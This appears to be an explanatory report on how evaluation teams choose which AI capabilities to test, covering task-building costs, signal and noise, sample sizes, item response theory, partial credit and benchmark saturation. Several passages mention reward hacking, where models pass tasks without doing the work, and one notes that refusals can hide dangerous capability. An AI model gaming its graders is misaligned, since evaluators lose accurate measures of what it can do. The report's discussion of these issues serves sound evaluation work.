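# Choosing which AI capabilities to build evaluations for when resources are limited

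## Capability evaluations, what they cost and why teams must choose

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as find a security flaw in a program or plan a laboratory procedure. It differs from a test of what a model tends to do, such as whether it flatters its users. AI developers, governments and outside researchers rely on capability evaluations to follow progress and to judge when a model needs stronger safeguards. A good evaluation can take months of skilled work, and no team has the resources to build one for each of the many abilities that might matter, so every team has to choose which abilities to test.

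### The parts of an evaluation

Many early tests of language models were lists of questions with short answers. Today's models also work as agents: they run programs, open files and take many steps towards a goal. Testing this work requires a more elaborate setup. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task called munge_data, in which the model receives example files that show how data in one format should look in another. The model has to work out the conversion rules and write a program that applies them. The task takes a human professional about 56 minutes.

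The instruction is the written statement of the goal. The model works in an environment that includes the tools and files it can use and a grader, which is a program that checks the result. A grader for a conversion task could run the model's program on new files and compare the output with the correct answers. The resulting score is either pass or fail, or a number with a pass mark. For their tasks with numerical scores, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human performance.

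The study used 170 tasks, from questions that take a person one second to jobs that take 30 hours. A task suite is a set of tasks scored together, and a benchmark is a suite with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare models.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through its prompts, tools and computing budget. Two models with the same skill can get different scores if testers put more effort into eliciting one of them. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the model. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that ran the study, uses human baselines to express a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%.

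### What it costs to build one

David Rein of METR said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (episode *47*, 2026) that creating tasks is the most expensive and difficult part of this work. Published figures for the labour per task vary about tenfold across benchmarks. *AgentSynth* (2025) gives about 4.4 hours per task for OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and about 17 hours for TheAgentCompany, whose builders spent 3,000 hours on 175 tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports that software maintainers spent more than 40 hours per task on FrontierCode, a newer coding benchmark.

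Market prices support this. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people about the trade in tasks and environments. AI companies buy these mostly for training, but can also use them for testing. Most quotes were between $200 and $2,000 per task, and $20,000 was possible but rare. A simulated website cost around $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, 40 hours of work costs $2,000, the top of the usual range for a task.

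Much of the effort goes into checking that a task is solvable and that the grader works correctly. Builders commonly write a reference solution and run it through the grader. *SkillsBench* (2026) accepts a task only if its reference solution passes every time. This catches impossible tasks, but the grader may still reject other correct answers.

Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, shows how many faults can go unnoticed in an evaluation. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a sealed software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The Chinese developer Z.ai still found that the instructions and tests disagreed in 11 of the 89 tasks. It also found faults in the environments, including a missing utility that crashed the agent. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Z.ai's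 repairs to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a starker case from a coding benchmark. None of the five systems tested had solved one of the tasks, which would have suggested that it was beyond current AI, but all five solved it once the instruction included a requirement that the original had left out.

Baselines are the next large expense. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 of them, totalling 2,529 hours of skilled work. At $50 an hour, that work would cost about $126,000, which fits Rein's recollection that the main set cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only successful attempts count towards the estimate of how long a task takes, and 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

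Longer tasks cost more to baseline. Lee calculates that a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their day jobs for weeks to provide one. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* urged METR to add longer tasks. In the comments on that post, one person estimated that the existing, incomplete baselines had taken several researcher-years, and a METR researcher added that long tasks are hard to make whatever the budget.

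METR has therefore relied partly on estimates of how long tasks take people. In the version of its suite that METR (2026) released in January, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the growth rate of time horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A team can therefore save on human baselines if it wants only a trend, but it has less room to do so if it must say whether a model has passed a fixed level.

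AI models can now do some of the work of building evaluations, and for short tasks the savings are large. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of personal-assistant work, reports a cost of $35 to $40 per accepted task, with people checking the result. For *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether models can reason about what others know, each candidate task cost $0.74 to generate. Most candidates failed the quality checks, and each task that passed cost $9.70 in total. Checking takes most of the effort here too. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, checks and the revisions they triggered accounted for 69% of the text that models processed during construction.

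Those projects used models to fill in a design that people had settled. When METR had models design new evaluations from scratch, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So as of November 2026, automation has made tasks cheaper to produce, but people still have to judge what is worth testing.

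An evaluation suite needs upkeep after release. METR's January revision, ten months after the first version of its suite, removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73. The usual reasons for removing or changing a task were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and reward hacking, where a model could pass a task without doing the work. A revision also means retesting older models, but METR retested only 14 of 33, partly because some were no longer available.

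### What it costs to run one

Once a suite exists, each new model must be tested, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what one round of testing involves. Staff set up access to the model and study how it behaves. They elicit the model's abilities on a small development set of tasks, choosing the software that gives the model its tools and fixing failures unrelated to ability. Then they launch six independent runs of every task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all.

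Running an evaluation and checking the results typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but in practice staff have to restart them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had a large enough computing budget. Automatic searches and manual checks flag runs that look like reward hacking, and several people review the flagged transcripts and decide the final scores.

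Fees for using the models are often modest. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Long tasks can cost much more. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a suite of 77 tasks, an attempt cost $48.40 on average, and the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for the cheapest model to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. METR allowed each run up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

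Running an evaluation can eventually cost more than building it. If 77 long tasks cost $2,000 each to build, the total would be $154,000. At $48.40 an attempt, with one attempt per task for each model, running costs would reach that total after about 40 models. With six attempts per task, as at METR, they would reach it after about seven.

The costs of building a suite and of running it still call for different decisions. METR says its capacity is too limited to promise coverage of every notable release. It tends to favour evaluations that people will use to assess risks from AI autonomy, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. If METR skips a model, it can usually return to it later and have a result within weeks. But if nobody has built a suite for a capability, more computing power won't produce a measurement that month. Teams have to choose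 what to build earlier, and that choice is harder to reverse, especially now that METR's suite is running short of tasks that the best models fail.

### Who chooses, and the case for equal shares

The right choice depends on whom the results are for. Developers need to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they must act. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Developers also run evaluations to publish the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

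Independent evaluators help outsiders decide whether to believe a developer's account. After Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached its threshold, it invited METR to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. That is a lot of expert time for one question about one developer. The work also depended on the developer's cooperation. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

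Government institutes advise officials who must decide what to require of developers and what threats to prepare for. Some also build shared tools, such as the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software Inspect, which METR now uses to run its evaluations. Academic benchmark builders mostly serve other researchers, who want to know which methods work and which problems remain. These builders face the same limits on a smaller scale. *STAGE-Claw* has only 40 tasks because exhaustive coverage would have taken too much time and money.

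The simplest approach is to divide effort equally among the capabilities that concern the team, so that with a budget *B* and *n* capabilities each one gets *B*/*n*. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, takes a similar approach, with 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates GDPval's cost by assuming five reviews per task at 109 minutes each, which comes to about 12,000 hours of expert review. Equal numbers of tasks do not mean equal spending, since an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than an hour of a clerk's.

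Dividing evaluation resources equally among capabilities looks fair because nobody has to defend a ranking. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity get the same treatment, and critics cannot easily accuse a developer of testing only where its models look harmless. An equal split is also easier to explain to outsiders.

Testing everything on the list also looks safe when a team does not know where a danger will appear. Daniel Filan raised a related worry about METR's focus on software when he interviewed Rein for AXRP. If AI needs five skills to improve itself without human help, he argued, there is a huge difference between having four and having all five, and a suite that covers only some of the skills could miss it. Rein called the concern legitimate but hoped that varied tasks would also give some indication of skills they did not test directly.

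A team that splits $200,000 equally among ten capabilities has $20,000 for each. At the usual market prices, that buys between ten and a hundred tasks per capability, not counting baselines. At METR's minimum rate, it would instead pay two people to attempt a single 160-hour task. This budget may be plenty for some capabilities and buy nothing usable for others, depending on how many tasks it takes to tell one model from another and how difficult those tasks must be.

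## Signal, noise and task difficulty

An evaluation can distinguish two models only if their scores differ by more than chance would produce. Signal is how far apart the scores are for models that differ in ability. Noise is variation in scores caused by anything other than ability. The balance of signal and noise depends on how many tasks the evaluation has and how hard they are for the models being tested.

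### Measuring signal and noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms exactly. Most of the researchers work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that trains open language models. Developers like Ai2 test ideas on small, cheap models to decide how to train a large one, and the researchers wanted to know which benchmarks they could trust for those decisions.

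To measure signal, they take a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing power, find the largest gap between any two of their scores, and divide it by the group's average score:

signal = max |m_j − m_k| / mean score

To measure noise, they use a single model. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the last few should be almost equally able. If their scores on a benchmark still jump about, the jumps are noise. The measure is the standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores, divided by their average:

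noise = √( Σ(m_i − mean)² / (n − 1) ) / mean score

Suppose a group of models scores between 30% and 42%, with an average of 36%. The signal is the 12-point range divided by the average, or 0.33. If one model's last checkpoints average 36% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the noise is 0.9 divided by 36, or 0.025. Dividing the signal by the noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 13.

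"Signal and Noise: A Framework for Reducing Uncertainty in Language Model Evaluation" analyzes results from 465 models on 30 benchmarks. Its main test used models trained on 25 different datasets, in sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters. It measured each benchmark's decision accuracy, which is the share of dataset pairs for which the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. Differences in the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks (R² = 0.626), while signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. Neither HellaSwag, a test of common sense, nor ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, gives much confidence in a ranking of small models, because HellaSwag scores were stable but too close together and ARC Challenge scores were spread out but noisy.

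Three changes raised the ratio or reduced the noise. One was to drop the parts of a benchmark with the lowest ratios. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and using only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points compared with using all 57. There is only weak evidence that a low ratio indicates bad questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about seven expected by chance.

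Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints also helped, raising decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46%, which is worse than chance, to 77%. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. It also requires a reference answer, so it is poorly suited to agent tasks with many acceptable solutions.

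A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio also depends on which models take it. According to Ai2's *Signal and Noise* blog post, the most useful benchmarks for small models differed from those for large ones. Because the signal formula uses only the highest and lowest scores, a benchmark can have a high signal even when the top five models are tied. The next section describes an index that uses only the top models.

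Heineman and colleagues measured noise as variation between training steps. An evaluator testing a finished model faces other kinds of noise. A small set of tasks may happen to suit one model. A model's output is partly random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Graders make mistakes, and testers may elicit one model's abilities better than another's.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

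Suppose two models score 80% and 83% on 200 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random draw from all the tasks the builders could have written. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one draw to another. For a pass rate p on n tasks it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.8 points for the first model and 2.7 for the second. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(2.8² + 2.7²), or about 3.9 points.

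The three-point gap is therefore smaller than one standard error. Researchers usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance would produce only one time in 20 if the models were equally good. The number of tasks needed for that is:

n = 1.96² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 1,300

With 1,300 tasks, the chance of detecting a true three-point difference would be only 50%, because the measured gap would fall below three points about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 2,600 tasks, because 1.96 in Miller's formula becomes 1.96 + 0.84.

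Few agent evaluations have nearly this many tasks. The $20,000 share in the earlier example paid for between ten and a hundred. If two models each pass about half of their tasks, the gap between their scores must reach roughly 14 percentage points on 100 tasks, or about 44 points on ten, to equal 1.96 standard errors. When tasks are expensive, an equal share of the budget may therefore pay for a test that can detect only very large differences.

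Comparing the models task by task reduces the number of tasks needed. If both models attempt the same tasks, only those that one passes and the other fails affect the gap. In the example, two models whose successes were unrelated would disagree on about 30% of tasks. Real models tend to find the same tasks hard, so they disagree less often and the measured gap varies less. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the gap per task was about p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score alone. By that rule, the example needs about 680 tasks instead of 1,300.

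Running each task several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the models' answers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many published improvements are only two or three points and are based on a single run.

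A model's temperature setting controls how freely it varies its choices. Lowering it to zero did not remove all the randomness from scores, and one model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, since this can change what the test measures.

Repeated runs can only partly reduce the noise in a model's score, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Running each task twice instead of once then cuts the variance of the score by a third. Six runs, the number METR uses, cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

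Repetition works best together with task-by-task comparison. Wang reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the result to count as significant with neither method, about eight points with either one alone, and between two and four with both. With both methods, a three-point gap on 200 tasks might be detectable after all. Repeating tasks is also much cheaper than building new ones. If a task costs $2,000 to build and $48 to attempt, as in the examples above, the money for one more task would pay for 41 more attempts.

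The number of runs needed depends on what is being compared. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, for coding agents on a single task, detecting an upgrade to the underlying model would take about 21 runs of each version. Telling apart different agent programs that use the same model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each.

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Builders often save money by writing many tasks for one environment, and a model that cannot handle the environment will fail them all. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions. A team that pays $20,000 for a simulated website and writes 50 tasks for it may have the equivalent of far fewer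 than 50 independent tasks.

Evaluations that use human graders are also subject to sampling noise. In some of them, people see answers from two models and choose the better one. Wilson Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that if people prefer one model 56% of the time, a study needs about 730 judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. A smaller study that finds no difference may have collected too few judgments.

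### Matching difficulty to ability

The number of tasks is only half of the matter, because some tasks reveal much more than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, explains why. An item is a single task. In the common two-parameter version of the theory, the probability P that a model passes a task is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. The number a is the task's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing.

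If two models' abilities are one unit apart and a = 1, the stronger model passes a task midway between them in difficulty 62% of the time, and the weaker one passes it 38% of the time. On a task four units harder, their pass rates are 2.9% and 1.1%. Both will almost always fail, so their results give little sign of which is better.

Fisher information measures how precisely a result on a task lets us estimate a model's ability. In this version of the theory, it equals a²P(1 − P). The table shows its value for a = 1.

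| Distance between difficulty and ability | Chance of passing (easier task / harder task) | Information | Tasks needed to equal one well-matched task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% / 5% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% / 2% | 0.018 | 14 |

Information adds up across tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred well-matched tasks give a standard error of 0.2 units, while a hundred tasks that are all four units too hard or too easy cost the same to build and give 0.75 units. High discrimination helps only when a task's difficulty is close to the ability being measured. A task with discrimination a = 2 carries four times as much information as one with a = 1 when difficulty matches ability, but less when difficulty and ability are two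 units apart.

This is the formal reason a team learns so little about how models compare from trivially easy or impossible tasks. A task that every model fails adds nothing to any score, so it doesn't change the gaps between models, though the failure may still matter to someone deciding about safeguards, as a later section explains.

Experiments broadly support the theory when the aim is to rank models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* compares ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks from each of eight agent benchmarks, based on how well the smaller set reproduces the full benchmark's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same. Tasks with a pass rate of 30% to 70% in earlier attempts gave an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest tasks. Keeping only these mid-difficulty tasks typically cut the number of tasks to run by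 44% to 70%.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, chose tasks for each model during the test. After every answer, their method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the task that is most informative about models at that level. They tested it on checkpoints from six models, using results on one benchmark to predict each checkpoint's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions, the predictions were wrong by an average of 20.0 places when questions were chosen at random and 10.1 when they were chosen adaptively. With 500 questions, the average errors were 9.1 places for random selection and 8.3 for adaptive selection. Good selection therefore matters most when there are few tasks, as is usual in agent evaluations.

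The tasks that best separate models can rank them well and still give a poor estimate of the full benchmark score, because they are not a representative sample of the benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026) estimated a model's full score on OSWorld, the benchmark of ordinary computer use, from 32 of its tasks. A selection method inspired by item response theory was off by 8.1 points on average, while random selection was off by 5.9. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also found that rankings held up much better than predicted scores when the agents changed. A team that wants a score to represent a whole field of work needs a representative sample of that work, including the easy parts.

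The theory has other weaknesses. Wang points out that when models' answers vary a lot from run to run, we can't reliably tell from the data which tasks are informative. Giving each model a single ability number also leaves out real differences between models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the theory to allow for models that do better on some kinds of task than their overall ability suggests.

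For a team building a new evaluation, the bigger obstacle is that estimating difficulty requires results from models that have tried the tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends running five to ten agents on the full set of tasks to get a usable first estimate. If no model has solved any of a group of tasks, the results cannot show which is hardest, and Hofmann and colleagues' method gives them all the same maximum difficulty.

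There is also a case for spreading tasks across many levels of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove that if a benchmark has no tasks in some band of difficulty, a model can improve within that band without changing its expected score. Running the existing tasks more often will not reveal the improvement. They also prove that an even spread is the safest choice for builders who don't know where the differences between models will lie. Ten of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined were far from even, meaning that their tasks would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread.

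The best mix of task difficulties depends on what the team knows about the models' ability and how long the evaluation has to last. If the team wants to compare two current models and roughly knows their ability, it should choose mostly tasks near that level. To follow several generations of models, it should include a wider range of difficulty, even though many tasks will then provide little information about any one model.

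### When every model fails

A model can fail a task through bad luck. If it fails all six of METR's usual runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. After a hundred failures in a row, that upper limit would be about 3%. But when several models fail a whole group of tasks, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Either the tasks are too hard, or they are broken, or the testers did not elicit the models' full ability. Hard tasks may become useful as models improve, but broken tasks need repair, and if elicitation was weak, the models need to be tested again.

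A broken task can look exactly like a hard one, as the SWE-Bench Pro task with the missing requirement did. Even when a reference solution passes the grader, the instruction may leave out something a model needs to find the answer. To check for this, someone who has not seen the solution has to attempt the task with only what the model receives. Transcripts can also help. If they show several models reaching similar, sensible answers that the grader rejects for the same reason, the fault is more likely to be in the grader than in the models.

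Statistics can flag some faulty tasks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a version of item response theory that also estimates, for each task, the chance of passing by guessing and an upper limit on success, called feasibility, that applies however able the model is. If a grader wrongly rejects four in ten correct answers, even the best models will level off at about 60%, and the estimated feasibility should be close to that. But this works only when some models pass. If every model fails, the results are as consistent with zero feasibility as with extreme difficulty, and someone has to inspect the task.

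Evaluators can easily underestimate how much elicitation affects a model's score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model, in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps. It solved 63.5% of tasks in one and 34.9% in the other. The number of attempts also affects the score. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt and 52.9% when only one of five attempts had to succeed.

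Testers can look for weak elicitation by changing the scaffold and raising the limits on time and computing. Easy tasks that use the same tools can serve as a control. If a model fails those too, its failure on the hard tasks may have nothing to do with their difficulty. Testers can also give the model the first half of a solution. If it completes the rest, the tools and the grader work, and the obstacle is in the half the testers supplied.

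### Partial credit

Even when tasks really are too hard, a team can often get more information from them by giving partial credit. Wang notes that an agent may work for a long time on a difficult task and produce only a pass or a fail. Partial credit records some of the progress it made. With milestone scoring, the builders divide a task into steps and award points for each one completed. In a data conversion task, the milestones might be reading the files correctly, finding the conversion rules, and writing a program that handles the simple cases.

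Giving credit for completed steps can reduce the number of tasks needed to tell two models apart. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model must complete each one before starting the next. A stronger model has a 50% chance of completing each step, and a weaker model has a 30% chance. The stronger model finishes the whole task 3.1% of the time and the weaker one 0.2%, so a pass-or-fail grader records almost all attempts as failures. A team would need about 150 tasks before the expected gap in pass rates reached 1.96 standard errors. If the grader instead counts completed steps, the models average 0.97 and 0.43 steps per task, and about 30 tasks are enough.

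The gains that Heineman and colleagues got from continuous scores have the same cause. They were especially large on tasks that small models could not do at all, because the probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise long before the model can produce that answer. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) adapts item response theory and adaptive testing to continuous scores, so evaluators can also use these methods with partial credit.

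Partial scores can be very noisy, however, so tasks scored this way still need repeated runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, reports a task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across identical runs. On another task, an expense claim, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on a later one.

The choice of milestones matters even more. If the first two steps are opening a file and reading it, partial credit will separate models by how well they handle files, when the team may have wanted to know whether the models could do the science that follows. Fixed milestones also penalise a model that finds a different route to the right result. A model that completes four of five steps has not shown that it can complete the fifth, which may be the one that makes the capability dangerous or valuable.

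### When spread does not come from ability

A wide and stable spread of scores can reflect differences in how often models refuse questions rather than in their capability. Suppose two models could each correctly answer 70% of the questions in a 200-question evaluation about laboratory work. The first model attempts every question and scores 70%. The second refuses 40% of the questions because they sound dangerous, and scores 42%. The 28-point gap is almost six standard errors and would appear again on every run, so the evaluation would look excellent by the measures in this section.

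Formatting can do the same thing. If a grader accepts an answer only when it appears on the last line in a particular form, a model that tends to add a closing remark will lose marks for correct work. Heineman and colleagues calculate signal from how far apart the scores are, whatever the reason. Validity is a separate property: whether a score reflects the capability that the evaluation is supposed to measure. More tasks and more runs make a score more precise, but they cannot make it valid.

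The scaffold can also create or hide a gap between models. In one of the two scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues used, Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 63.5% to 31.4%. In the other, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%. An evaluator who ran only the second scaffold would have called the models equal. Comparing each model's best score across the two scaffolds still gives a gap of 29 points, so the wide gap was closer to the truth here, and the narrow one resulted from weak elicitation of Devstral-2. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes a similar problem, in which the ranking of coding agents depended on the model they were using.

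A task's discrimination, meaning how well it separates strong models from weak ones, can depend on its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the same questions in different languages. If a mathematics question discriminates well because of the mathematics, it should do so in German as well as in English. But the average correlation between a question's discrimination in one language and in another was only about 0.10, which the paper attributes to surface features of the wording. Uncertain estimates would also lower the correlation, so the true link may be stronger, but the result is still a reason not to choose tasks by discrimination alone.

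Graders can reward the wrong thing. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites an audit that found serious flaws in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. In some, a trivial agent could pass tasks without having the skill being tested, and in others the grader gave credit for incorrect work. If some models exploit these flaws more than others, the scores will spread out for that reason.

The easiest check is to count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. In the laboratory example, the second model answered 120 questions and got 84 (70%) right, so the apparent difference disappears. This is only a first check, because a model may refuse the hardest questions, which would raise its score on the rest. Testers can also reword a sample of tasks, have a person regrade some of the failures, and see whether the ranking stays the same. Hofmann and colleagues used a stronger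 test, checking whether the results predict performance on a different benchmark of the same ability.

Refusals matter most when the capability is dangerous. The second model in the example looks much less risky than the first, but a user who gets around its refusals gets the same knowledge. A developer can find out whether a model has the knowledge by testing a version that it has not trained to refuse. Outside evaluators usually need the developer's help to do this, so they should check whether they can get it before paying for the full set of tasks.

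## Saturation and what is mistaken for it

An evaluation that measures the right capability and separates today's models well can still lose its value as models improve. It is saturated when the best models pass nearly every task, which leaves a better model almost no room to score higher. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that builders often respond by retiring the benchmark and writing a harder one. A team that wrongly calls an evaluation saturated may therefore pay for new tasks when it only needed to repair the old ones.

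### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top models' scores must be too close to tell apart statistically, and they must be near the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score models can reach. The ceiling may be below 100%, because some tasks have wrong answer keys or graders that reject correct work.

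If the top models are tied but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A new kind of model may break the tie later. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), the slides that accompany the paper, gives the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which models clustered until a technical breakthrough separated them again. ARC-AGI-1 has since become saturated. The five models with ARC-AGI-1 scores in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, all scored between 97.5% and 98.5%.

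Developers also call a benchmark saturated when a single model reaches the top. OpenAI uses the word for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, OpenAI's previous model 78.5%, and Claude Opus 5 70%, so the benchmark still separates these models well. But it lacks headroom, the range of ability above today's best model that an evaluation can still measure. A team could use it to compare the models of September 2026, but not to find out whether Astra's successor is better than Astra.

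Reaching human level is also different from saturation. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs answer 65% of them correctly, and the best model now answers 96.3%. The benchmark therefore kept measuring progress for about 31 points after models passed the experts. It stopped being useful to some evaluators only later. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists three models between 94.7% and 95.5% as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition of saturation because a benchmark can still measure progress after models pass humans, and because good human baselines are often unavailable.

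A perfect score also doesn't show that a model has mastered the capability. OpenAI worried that its models had learned about ExploitBench's older software flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39% on the new version. Some of the drop may have come from harder tasks, but Astra still failed most attempts at the kind of work it had previously done perfectly.

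### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1, which they can calculate from a public leaderboard. They start with the scores of the top five models, s₁ to s₅, and estimate the standard error of each:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = √n

This is the formula from the previous section, except that it replaces the number of tasks, n, with its square root. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks counts as if it had about 32. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and using n itself would make the standard errors of the largest ones so small that their index would almost always be close to zero.

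The next step is the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models:

SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by this error gives R, which shows how large the spread at the top is compared with the expected noise. The index S then falls from 1 towards 0 as R grows:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

An S below 0.01 counts as very low saturation, up to 0.3 as low, up to 0.7 as moderate, up to 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or above as very high.

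Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 tasks and the fifth-best scores 93%. With an effective size of 31.6, the standard error of the gap is √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 31.6), or about 0.060. R is therefore 0.02 / 0.060, or 0.34, and S is 0.89, which makes the benchmark highly saturated, just short of the top category.

With the full 1,000 tasks in the formula, the standard error of the gap is 0.0106, R is 1.88 and S is 0.03, so the same two scores now indicate low saturation. In general, using the full number of tasks raises S to the power √n, which is about 32 for a benchmark of 1,000 tasks.

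The choice also matters for real benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures for five, and the last two columns of this table follow from those figures.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index as published | Index with full size | Gap in standard errors, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
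| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
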